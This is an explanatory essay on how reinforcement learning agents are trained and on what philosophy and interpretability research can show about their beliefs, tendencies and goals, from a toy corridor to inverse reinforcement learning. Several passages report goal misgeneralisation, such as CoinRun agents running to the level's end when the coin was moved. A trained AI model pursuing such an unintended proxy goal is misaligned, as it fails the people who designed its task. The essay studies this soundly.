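# Beliefs, tendencies and goals in reinforcement learning agents, and what interpretability methods can show about them

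## What a reinforcement learning agent is made of

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a numerical score for what has just happened. A training procedure uses these scores to adjust the program so that high scores become more frequent. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play board games and video games and to control robots. More recently, they have used it to make language models better at reasoning.

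Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, nobody sets by hand. Someone who watches such a network move through a maze and stop at a piece of cheese can see what it does without knowing why. Observers often describe it as they would a person or an animal, saying that it thinks the cheese is round the corner, tends to keep left or wants the cheese. Interpretability research studies what trained networks compute by watching their behaviour, measuring the numbers inside them or changing those numbers. Whether these methods can show that claims about a network's beliefs, tendencies and goals are true depends partly on what the network contains, and a toy example is enough to set out the parts.

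### A corridor with a coin

A simple example is a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from the left, with a coin in square 4. The agent, the program that acts, starts at random in one of the other three squares. At each step it receives an observation, here a complete picture of the corridor showing where the agent and the coin are. It then takes one of two actions, left or right. Moving left from square 1 leaves the agent where it was, because it hits a wall. The run, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the coin.

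A policy is a function that gives the probability of each action for each observation. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "go left or right with equal probability, whatever the observation". Saying that the agent chooses an action means only that the program draws one at random according to these probabilities.

The reward is the number that the training signal gives at each step: 1 for the step that lands on the coin and 0 for every other step. What training tries to increase is the return, the sum of rewards from a step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ for the one after, and so on, the return is

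G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the discount two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on for ever, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. Let the discount be 0.9.

The value of a square is the expected return from that square under a given policy. Under the policy "always go right", square 3 has value 1 because the next step lands on the coin. From square 2, the next step earns nothing and leads to square 3, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From square 1, it is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Square 4 has value 0 because the episode is over and no reward remains. Each value is the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the square it leads to. Most training methods use this relation.

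A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action and then following the policy. Going left from square 3 gives no reward and leads to square 2, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 1 for going right.

| Square | Value, always right | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Value, left or right at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
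| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The last column holds the values for an agent that moves at random. The corridor is the same, but the value of square 3 has dropped from 1 to 0.74 because a random agent often moves away from the coin before reaching it. A value is a forecast of return under one way of acting, not a measure of how much the agent likes the square.

### How training changes the policy

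In a real task nobody can work out the values by hand, so the agent has to estimate them from experience. Actor-critic training uses two components. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value function in the practical sense of the term, a learned estimate of the return to expect from each state (a state being a full description of the situation, here the positions of agent and coin). After every step the training procedure computes an error:

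error = reward + 0.9 × (critic's estimate for the new square) − (critic's estimate for the old square)

A positive error means the step turned out better than the critic estimated. The procedure then raises the critic's estimate for the old square and makes the actor more likely to take the same action in that situation. A negative error has the opposite effects.

Suppose the critic starts with an estimate of 0 for every square and changes an estimate by half of each error. In the first episode, the agent starts in square 2 and goes right twice. The first step gives an error of 0. The second reaches the coin and gives an error of 1, so going right from square 3 becomes more probable and the critic's estimate for square 3 rises to 0.5. In the next episode, the agent takes the same route. The step from square 2 to square 3 now gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so going right from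 square 2 also becomes more probable, even though that step earned no reward. Over repeated episodes, credit for the coin spreads back to earlier steps in this way. Once the policy reliably goes right and the critic's estimates for squares 1, 2 and 3 have reached 0.81, 0.9 and 1, a step right gives an error of 0. A step left from square 3 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so training makes that step less probable.

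With so few squares, a table could hold a separate entry for each. A neural network instead uses the same weights for every observation, so an adjustment after a step from square 3 also changes what the policy does in square 2 and what it would do in corridors that were not in training. The training distribution is the range of situations that training includes. In the corridor, it consists of three pictures, all with the coin on the right. Video games used in research often generate a new level at random for each episode, and Murphy describes the agent's task there as generalising across related environments drawn from a common distribution. A situation outside the training distribution is called out of distribution, and no reward has directly shaped the policy's behaviour in it.

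Some agents have no separate actor. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the example of the Deep Q-Network, in which a neural network estimates the Q-value of every action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

Both designs are usually model-free. A model is a component that predicts how the environment will change and what reward will follow from an action. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates model-based from model-free methods by whether the agent explicitly learns such a component. A model-based agent in the corridor might store the entries "right from square 2 leads to square 3" and "entering square 4 gives a reward of 1". If the coin became worthless, the agent could change the second entry and work out a new policy without taking a step. A model-free agent would have to walk the corridor again, probably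 many times, while the effect of new errors spread from the coin back to earlier squares. The label "model-free" describes how the agent was built and trained, so a model-free network may still have learned to compute something like a prediction of where its moves lead.

### Layers, activations and channels

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. An activation is one of these numbers, computed for a particular input. Activations change with every observation, even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

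For images, researchers generally use convolutional networks, whose layers apply small filters at every position of the picture. The corridor can be treated as a tiny image made of two grids, one marking the agent and one marking the coin. With the agent in square 3 and the coin in square 4, the grids are 0 0 1 0 and 0 0 0 1. Suppose a filter adds the agent grid's value at each square to the coin grid's value one square to the right, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Its output is 0 0 1 0. If the agent is in square 2 instead, the output is 0 0 0 0, because the filter gives a 1 only where the agent is immediately to the left of the coin. The grid of outputs from one filter is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation.

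That filter has a clear meaning because its weights were chosen to give it one. Training adjusts weights only to improve the return and the critic's estimates, so a learned channel need not match any description a person would think of. A network large enough to be useful may have dozens of channels in each of many layers. The actor's last layer turns the result into one score per action, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities.

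### When an agent needs memory

The corridor agent doesn't need memory, because each observation contains everything that matters for the next move. In many other tasks, observations leave out some of this information, which researchers call partial observability. For example, a robot in a building sees only the room it is in, and two rooms may look the same.

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, use another four-square corridor to show what difference it makes. The goal is the third square, and reaching it sends the agent at random to one of the other three. The problem is trivial if the agent can observe its position. If it can observe only whether it is at the goal, a policy without memory must treat the other three squares alike. An agent that always goes right can end up pushing against the right-hand wall for ever,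 and always going left fails at the other end. The best policy without memory chooses at random, going right about 72 per cent of the time, and takes nearly three steps on average to reach the goal. Cassandra and colleagues' algorithm found a better policy, which is to go right, right, then left, stopping as soon as the goal appears. This takes two steps on average, but the agent has to remember how far through the pattern it is.

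One remedy is to give the policy the last few observations together. A more flexible one is to use a recurrent network. At each step, the network computes a set of activations, called its hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the latest observation, and the policy acts on the result. For the pattern above, a hidden state that distinguished three stages would be enough. (The literature also uses "hidden state" for whatever the agent cannot observe in its environment.) Murphy writes that an agent's internal states "reflect its beliefs about the environment", which is convenient shorthand. Experiments are needed to show whether, and in what respects, a given network's hidden state does reflect the environment.

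### What the reward leaves behind

The actor in the coin corridor takes two grids as input and outputs two probabilities. The reward, which is in neither the input nor the output, affects the actor only through the error that adjusts its weights during training. Switching the reward off after training would therefore not change the actor's moves.

This fits poorly with how the field usually describes an agent's goal. Saulières follows standard usage in defining the goal as maximising cumulative reward. That definition works for the problem training is meant to solve, but it may well be false of the network that training produces. Turner argues this at length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about model-free methods that, like actor-critic training, adjust the policy directly. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and that training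 equally strengthens whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object an agent ever meets, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Turner also predicts that trained agents generally will not come to value reward for its own sake. This prediction concerns what training tends to produce, and it doesn't follow from the wiring alone.

The wiring also does not rule out information about reward inside a finished policy. A Deep Q-Network estimates return by design. Actors and critics often share their early layers, so activations that help to predict return may be available to the policy as well. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that any sufficiently capable policy may carry such information implicitly. In an idealised form of training that adds a reward bonus for keeping actions varied, the odds the best policy gives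 to one action over another depend exactly on the difference between their Q-values. The paper uses this result to motivate a search, not as a proof. The corridor gives a reason for caution, because "always go right" earns the highest possible return from every square, yet a network could implement it with one constant that favours "right". No value inside the network would need to fall from 1 to 0.81 as the coin gets further away.

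Such a network would not need to register the coin either. A different network could compare the two grids and favour whichever direction the coin lies in. On all three pictures in the training distribution, the two networks could give identical probabilities, so "go right" and "go to the coin" would earn identical returns. If training produces one rule and not the other, the cause must be something other than the rewards, perhaps the network's design or which rule is easier to learn. If the coin had sometimes been in square 1, the returns would have differed, because "go right" would have earned nothing in those episodes. The two rules also earn the same returns in CoinRun, a platform game, when the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and found that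 they generally still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else.

The corridor agent has a belief about the coin's position, for example, if something inside it carries information about that position, can be wrong about it, and guides the agent's moves. Its tendencies are what it regularly does under stated conditions, whatever the mechanism, such as going right from square 2 when the coin is in square 4. Its goals are the outcomes its moves would still adjust towards if someone moved the coin or put a wall in the way.

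## What it would take for a policy to have beliefs, tendencies and goals

One of the two corridor networks has a constant that favours "right", and the other compares the grids. Someone watching either network could say that it thinks the coin is on the right and wants to reach it. Whether that is true of both networks, one or neither depends on what it means to say that a system thinks or wants something. Philosophers have worked on that problem for decades, mostly with people and animals in mind, and they disagree about whether the inside of the system matters.

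### Beliefs and goals as patterns

On one view, a system's internal workings matter only indirectly to whether it has beliefs and goals. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from a method of prediction called the intentional stance. ("Intentional" here means "about something", as a belief may be about the weather, not "on purpose".) The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The physical stance instead predicts from an object's composition and the laws of physics. The design stance predicts that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

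Dennett's thesis is that a believer is just a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance. Its beliefs are the ones in the most predictive interpretation. This seems to make a lectern a believer, since we could say it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and has an overriding desire to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we learn nothing new from this prediction, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. The corridor network with the constant is similar to the lectern. We can predict that it will move right from squares 1, 2 and 3 by assuming that it wants the coin, but we can make the same prediction by assuming only that it goes right.

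*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition for taking talk of wants and beliefs seriously, which is that the talk must unite episodes that no single mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many ways, after many different sights and smells, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers just those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food shows what they have in common. A thermostat uses the same mechanism every time, so its wiring diagram already shows what the episodes have in common, without any talk of what the thermostat wants.

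Dennett argues that even if beliefs depend on how well a strategy predicts, they don't exist only for observers who need the strategy. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and never think of anyone as wanting anything. They would predict the exact finger movements of a broker phoning in an order for 500 General Motors shares, but miss that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. For Dennett, that pattern is there whether or not anyone looks for it, so how well the intentional stance works doesn't depend on who chooses to adopt it.

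Dispositional accounts also explain belief in terms of patterns, but don't tie those patterns to anyone's strategy for making predictions. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats believing as being disposed to do and experience certain things. Each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will typically go there when making tea, say "yes" when asked and feel surprised if there is none. A person with only some of these dispositions is an in-between case, and there need not be a hidden fact about whether they really have the belief. An agent that heads for the coin from most positions and ignores it from a few would also be an in-between case. The part of the account about experience is hard to apply to a policy because no accepted test shows whether a network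 experiences anything, so in practice only the behavioural part can be used.

In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) contrasts this superficial account (Schwitzgebel uses the same term) with deep accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the surface pattern. Schwitzgebel writes in *Superficialism about Belief* that, on views like Dennett's, even a block of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved exactly like a person who believes this, though such a block is presumably physically impossible.

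### Reasons as causes

The classic argument for looking deeper comes from Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection whose first paper dates from 1963. Davidson argues that giving someone's reason for an action means naming a belief and a "pro attitude", which may be a desire, a principle or a passing urge. For example, a person flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch will turn it on. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason and holds that it causes the action.

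Davidson thinks that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action. A driver approaching a turning might want to signal, know that raising an arm is the way to do it, and raise an arm only to stretch. The driver has a reason to raise an arm but doesn't act for that reason. The same can happen in a network. Suppose an actor and a critic share their early layers. The shared activations might track the coin's position accurately because the critic uses it, while a constant later in the network determines every move. The agent's moves would then fit the information about the coin without being caused by it.

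Later papers in Davidson's collection deny that any strict laws cover events described in psychological terms, so on his account a reason can cause an action even if no fixed rule translates reasons into brain states. Representational accounts make a stronger claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, they hold that central cases of belief involve having a representation in the head or mind with the same content as the belief. Belief-desire-intention theory also treats inner states as causes of what an agent does, and it adds intentions, which are the plans the agent has settled on.

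The blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) describes imaginary aliens who act and feel just as people do but have a very different inner architecture. If belief is tied to human architecture, the aliens don't believe what they seem to believe, which looks wrong. This is a good objection to requiring one particular architecture. It has less force against requiring some inner state that causes the behavior, which is all a causal account of a network needs.

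### From active concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies these accounts to trained networks. He argues that showing a concept is active in a network, as interpretability researchers often do, falls well short of finding a belief or a goal. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is still not enough, because a network that represents an earthquake may be registering that one has happened or aiming to cause one. Researchers need to identify a propositional attitude, which consists of a proposition and the network's relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it, supposing it or giving it a probability of 0.8.

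Chalmers proposes, as a long-term aim, a thought-logging system that would list a network's attitudes as it ran. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The idea adapts a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means, given every physical fact about him. For a network, the given facts are computational (weights, activations, inputs, outputs and training history), and nearly all of them are available, unlike the facts about Karl's brain. But nobody has a complete theory of how to get from the computational facts to attitudes.

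Chalmers avoids the argument over whether networks have minds by using a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes. These need not be mental states, and their content need not resemble a sentence, so a mouse's map of its surroundings can count. A thermostat can have them too, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Researchers can describe a policy's beliefs and goals in this sense without making any claim about consciousness.

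Most theories explain what makes a state inside a network about the coin by the information the state carries, by how the network uses it, or by both. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which might be those of training. Under the use principle, it represents whatever it directs the system's further processing and behaviour towards. Researchers check for information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from activations, and check for use by altering the activations and observing what the agent does.

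Chalmers also relies on the principle that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. We can therefore infer a system's goals from its behaviour only by assuming something about its beliefs, and vice versa. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept running to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere. They may have had the goal of reaching the end, or the goal of getting the coin and a false belief that it was at the end. Choosing between these explanations requires separate evidence about what the agents register.

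### The evidence each attribution needs

A policy needs less to have a tendency than to have a belief or a goal. Saying that an agent tends to go right describes a regularity in its behaviour, and the description needs conditions and a frequency, such as "in corridors with the coin in square 4, it goes right on 98 per cent of steps". Leaving out the conditions makes the claim much broader. The corridor agent's record supports "goes right when the coin is on the right" but provides no evidence about corridors where the coin is elsewhere.

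A belief needs an inner state that covaries with a fact, can be wrong about that fact, and affects what the agent does. A slightly harder corridor illustrates these requirements. Suppose the coin may lie at either end, the agent starts in the middle, and a cover hides the coin after the first step. A recurrent network solves the task, and one activation in its hidden state covaries with the coin's position, staying near 1 when the coin is on the right and near 0 when it is on the left. If a researcher moves the hidden coin from right to left, the activation stays at 1 and the agent walks to an empty square, which shows that the state can be wrong. If the researcher instead leaves the coin in place and sets the activation to 0, the agent goes left, which shows that the state affects the action.

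Without the possibility of error, "represents" would mean no more than "is caused by". Without the last requirement, the state might be information that the policy never uses, as with the critic's reading of the coin. Even a state that meets all three requirements might not be a belief about the coin. In this task, an activation that simply meant "go right" would also track the coin's side, lead the agent to the empty square, and alter its moves when changed. To tell a belief about the coin from a movement command, a researcher needs situations in which the same belief calls for a different move. If a wall forces the agent to start left to reach a coin on the right, a state about the coin should stay at 1, while a movement command should change.

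Breadth of use matters for the same reason in an experiment that Chalmers discusses, in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if the edit had changed a belief. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This is an in-between case on a dispositional account of belief, while on a representational account it is some evidence that the edit changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

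To have a goal, an agent has to keep adjusting its actions towards an outcome when the means and obstacles change. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a language model that moved one square at a time through a grid towards a marked goal. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. An agent that treated the key only as a means should now ignore it, but the model collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were steps towards the key. In another layout, where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

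These figures fit "it wants only to reach the goal square" better than "it wants keys", but they also show a tendency to go towards keys that a test with the door in place could not have revealed. Failure is harder to interpret than success because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. Whether the agent succeeds or fails, a behavioural test doesn't show what mechanism produced the behaviour. Davidson would also require a state that represents or favours the outcome and causes the adjustment.

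### A thermostat, a lookup table and a maze-solver

Even a thermostat passes the belief test. Many thermostats have a metal strip that bends with the room's temperature and, when the room cools, closes a switch that turns on the boiler. The strip can be wrong about the temperature, since a candle held under it will keep the boiler off in a freezing room. The bend also controls the boiler, since bending the strip by hand turns the boiler on. As for a goal, the thermostat adjusts to one kind of obstacle by running the boiler for longer when someone opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if someone cuts the wire to the boiler.

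Dennett grants the thermostat a minimal belief, but one with little definite content. The same control mechanism, attached to a float and a valve, would regulate the water level in a tank, so nothing in its organisation ties its state to heat. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers. With each addition, the device's inner states serve more functions, and there are fewer other jobs it could do unchanged. On this account, the content of a belief becomes more definite by degrees, and sufficiently rich behaviour limits how a system can be organised internally.

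A lookup-table policy is a harder case. If the coin can be in any of the four corridor squares and the agent in any of the other three, there are twelve possible pictures. A table with twelve entries can send the agent towards the coin from all of them, just as the network that compares the grids does. On accounts based on behaviour, the two policies have the same beliefs and goals, however limited. A causal account distinguishes them. The picture covaries with the coin's position, misleads the agent if someone tampers with it, and changes the action when changed, but that is true of the input to any working policy. The test is therefore informative only for states between the picture and the action, and the table has none. Rewriting the entry for "agent in square 2, coin in square 4" changes one move in one situation, and no single edit makes the agent act throughout as if the coin were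 somewhere else. The table's goal is also limited to these twelve pictures, because it has no entry for any other, such as a corridor with a wall in it.

A ten-by-ten grid in which each square is either wall or open has more than 10³⁰ layouts, so a network that reliably finds cheese in newly generated mazes can't be looking up each layout in a table. Dennett argues similarly that small increases in what a system must handle multiply its internal complexity, so a finite brain presumably relies on some compact and extensible scheme of representation. He considers this a good reason to search for inner representations, but not proof that any particular kind exists. Likewise, success in thousands of new mazes is indirect evidence that a policy computes something general, but it doesn't show what the policy computes.

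Testing whether a maze-solving network has tendencies, beliefs or goals takes a different experiment for each. To establish a tendency, researchers count what the agent does over many mazes, sorted by condition. To show a belief about the cheese, they need to find an internal state that might encode it, such as the cheese-tracking channels found in one maze-solving network, and show that changing that state redirects the agent. To identify a goal, they need mazes where the possible goals would lead the agent to different places. If the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, "reach the cheese", "reach the corner" and "reach the yellow thing" are all consistent with the agent's behavior in training. Moving the cheese tests the first against the second, and placing a yellow block elsewhere tests the third.

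### Xu and Rivera's measure

Some researchers want to measure how goal-directed a policy is without first guessing its goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the intentional stance and ask how well some reward function describes the policy. They compare two ways of generating policies at random. The first makes every policy equally likely. The second draws a random reward function, then takes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Their score is the policy's probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

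For example, in a world with two rooms, A and B, an agent can stay in its current room or switch at each step. This gives four policies that always take the same action in the same room. Each room is assigned a random reward, which the agent receives on every step that ends there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there.

| Policy | Probability as a random policy | Probability through a random reward | Score |
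|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Go to B and remain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch rooms at every step | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Listing every policy is infeasible in larger worlds, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to judge which method produced a given policy. If the two methods supply equal numbers of examples and the classifier gives probability p to the reward-based method, the score is p/(1 − p). For "go to A and remain", the correct p is 2/3, so the score is again 2. Another variant uses sparse rewards, in which only a few states or steps have a nonzero reward, on the theory that a policy suited to sparse rewards must look further ahead.

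In 10,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each, the most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it where it was. Policies derived from rewards did this less often. This clue can mislead, because the policy that switches between the two rooms forever never stays put and still scores 0. It seems to have caused a similar problem in Taxi, a small game about picking up and delivering a passenger. Xu and Rivera randomly altered policies trained on the game so that they stayed put less often. They expected the altered policies to look less goal-directed, but their classifiers rated them higher than the originals. They call the tests of generalisation in this game inconclusive.

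They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier given the models' activations could rank copies trained on a second set of problems by how sparse their training signal had been, so the training regime leaves a trace that carries over between datasets. The experiment relies on, but does not test, the assumption that a model corrected on one token per text has more of a goal than a model corrected on all of them.

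### The case against measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) treat this classifier as an example of the mechanistic approach, which looks for goals in a model's inner states. They are equally critical of formal measures that score behaviour against a candidate goal, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

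One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections, about granularity, is that any description of a goal allows a more detailed one that fits the same behaviour equally well. They see no general way to choose between the two. For example, if a mouse runs through a maze and eats the cheese, its goal may have been that piece of cheese or any piece. Its behaviour doesn't show whether buffalo cheese would do, or cheese tomorrow, or whether it would be enough to own the cheese legally.

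Experiments can test many of these distinctions, for example by replacing the cheese or delaying it. But a finite set of experiments will always leave finer distinctions untested, and some of those may have no answer. A goal can still be real at one level of detail and undefined at a finer one. In a joke of Dennett's, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, but the customer had no number in mind. Davidson likewise observes that someone who wants to turn on a light doesn't want to do it at a particular instant or in a particular manner, and that any of indefinitely many actions would satisfy the want. Anyone who attributes a goal should therefore state the level of detail at which they tested it.

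Their second objection is multiple realisability, the possibility that quite different mechanisms produce the same goal-directed behaviour. If being directed towards cheese has no common inner form, a probe has nothing general to detect. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of artificial data points, and the clouds were in different places for the two tasks. They then used a second classifier, the probe, to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and nonlinear probes both performed no better than chance. They interpret this to mean that networks do not directly encode goals.

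It can be hard to tell from a network's weights what it computes. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, a, and the result by another, b. With a = 2 and b = 3 it multiplies its input by 6, and with a = −2 and b = −3 it does the same. Changing the sign of just one weight makes it multiply by −6. No linear probe on a and b can sort such networks by what they compute, because positive and negative values of each weight occur equally in both groups. Running each network on the input 1 would sort them. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is therefore good evidence against reading a task from raw weights across separately trained networks. It is much weaker evidence about activations, which arise only when a network runs, and it shows little about agents, because a classifier that separates two clouds of points has no obstacles to get round and no choice of means to a goal.

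The most direct reply is that a researcher studying one network does not need other networks to encode information the same way. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained probes to detect from its activations whether, for example, a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activations so that the probe would detect a white tile there instead, the network produced moves that suited the altered board. This result would stand even if another Othello network stored the board in an entirely different form.

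Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of the reply by noting that even one system may pursue the same goal through several algorithms. A probe trained in some situations could then fail in others, though experimenters can check for that. A greater difficulty is that the reply works better for beliefs than for goals. Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and they can label examples with the tiles' positions because they know them. Chalmers observes that nobody has comparable independent information about a network's goals. And if a trained policy pursues the same outcome in every episode, its activations might contain nothing that varies with the goal for a probe to learn from. Altering the network and watching where the agent then heads may be the only way to identify its goal.

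The third objection is that an agent's goal depends partly on its environment. A mouse may search for cheese while registering only something yellow, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus even if the astronaut doesn't know it. Inspecting the mouse's internal states alone could not establish that its goal is cheese rather than yellowness. Chalmers accepts the underlying point and suggests that researchers either include facts about the environment in the interpretation or settle for narrower content, such as "the yellow thing around here", which depends only on the inner state. The narrower description is more useful for predicting what happens when someone puts a lemon in the maze.

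Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that having a goal requires any representation of it. They cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brains of mice encode progress through the structure of a task, which can guide the animal towards several possible outcomes. This is a serious problem for theories that require an explicit internal goal, but it does not affect the behavioural test, which depends only on whether the animal adjusts.

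Rajcic and Søgaard's appeal to Dennett is weaker. They think the intentional stance gives up on objective measurement, because several interpretations can predict well at once. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations can do about equally well, and treats that as a further fact about the system. How well an interpretation fits a system depends on both, but it is still a fact, just as it is a fact how well a key fits a lock. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations. That would provide more of the evidence that behavioural accounts rely on, but it would not answer the causal question.

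### Prediction, causes or both

The disagreement is partly about what it means to understand an agent. If understanding is the ability to predict, the predictions have to cover situations nobody has observed yet, since a list of past moves "predicts" the past perfectly. Even then, someone with an exact copy of a policy could predict the original's action probabilities in every situation by giving the copy the same observations, and still have no idea why the agent acts as it does.

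A causal account can fall short in the opposite way. A researcher might prove that one channel steers the agent in one maze and still be unable to predict what the agent will do in the next, where other channels may steer it. Chalmers thinks that most things have several good explanations, and he expects that a description of the algorithm will often predict better than talk of beliefs and goals. Talk of beliefs and goals, however, gives a reason for the action in terms a person can follow, and it generalises over mechanisms that have little else in common.

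The two demands are connected outside the training distribution. Anyone who knows which corridor network contains the constant and which contains the comparison can predict what each will do when the coin is on the left. Moving the coin there and watching would give the same answer for that corridor, but it would not show what either agent would do with a coin at each end.

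## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

An observer who cannot look inside either corridor network can still watch it in more corridors, and several methods infer goals and beliefs from records of such behaviour. The best known is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the ordinary problem of finding a policy that earns a given reward. It starts from a policy, usually assumed to be optimal, and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They also identified its main difficulty, which they call degeneracy, that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal.

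### One policy, many rewards

A reward fits an observed policy if, in every state, the policy's action has a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. For rewards that depend only on the state the agent is in, Ng and Russell's condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward of each state. P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π holds the same probabilities for the actions the policy takes. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix (I is the identity matrix) gives the value of every state under the policy, so the whole expression compares the value of where the policy's action leads with the value of where action a leads. The observer knows everything in the expression except R, which leaves a set of linear inequalities that a whole region of rewards satisfies. A reward of 0 in every state is always in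 that region, because every policy then does equally well.

The corridor shows how two non-trivial rewards can end up in the same region. Suppose the episode never ends, the agent can stay on the coin's square by pushing against the right-hand wall, and there is a mat in square 3. One reward gives 1 for every step that ends on the coin. The other gives the same, plus 0.5 for every step that ends on the mat. With a discount of 0.9, staying on the coin for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under both. Under the second reward, stepping back onto the mat and then returning to the coin for good is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the agent still does better to stay. Going right is also best from the other three squares under either reward. An observer with a complete record of "always go right" therefore cannot tell whether the mat is worth anything to the agent.

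Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate this ambiguity from a more superficial one. Multiplying every state's reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no optimal policy in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it. They include the all-zero reward in the same category. The mat is a case of experimental unidentifiability, where two rewards produce the same behaviour in the environment the observer used but would produce different behaviour in another.

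An observer can use a better-chosen corridor to tell whether the agent values the mat, and how much. The mat is against a wall one step to the agent's right, and the coin is against a wall several steps to its left. An agent rewarded only for the coin walks left however far away the coin is. If the agent also gets a reward of 0.5 for each step on the mat, staying there is worth 5. Walking to the coin is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31 if it is seven steps away and 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78 if it is eight, so this agent goes left at seven steps and right at eight. An observer who sees the switch at that distance learns that the mat is worth between 0.48 and 0.53 times as much as the coin.

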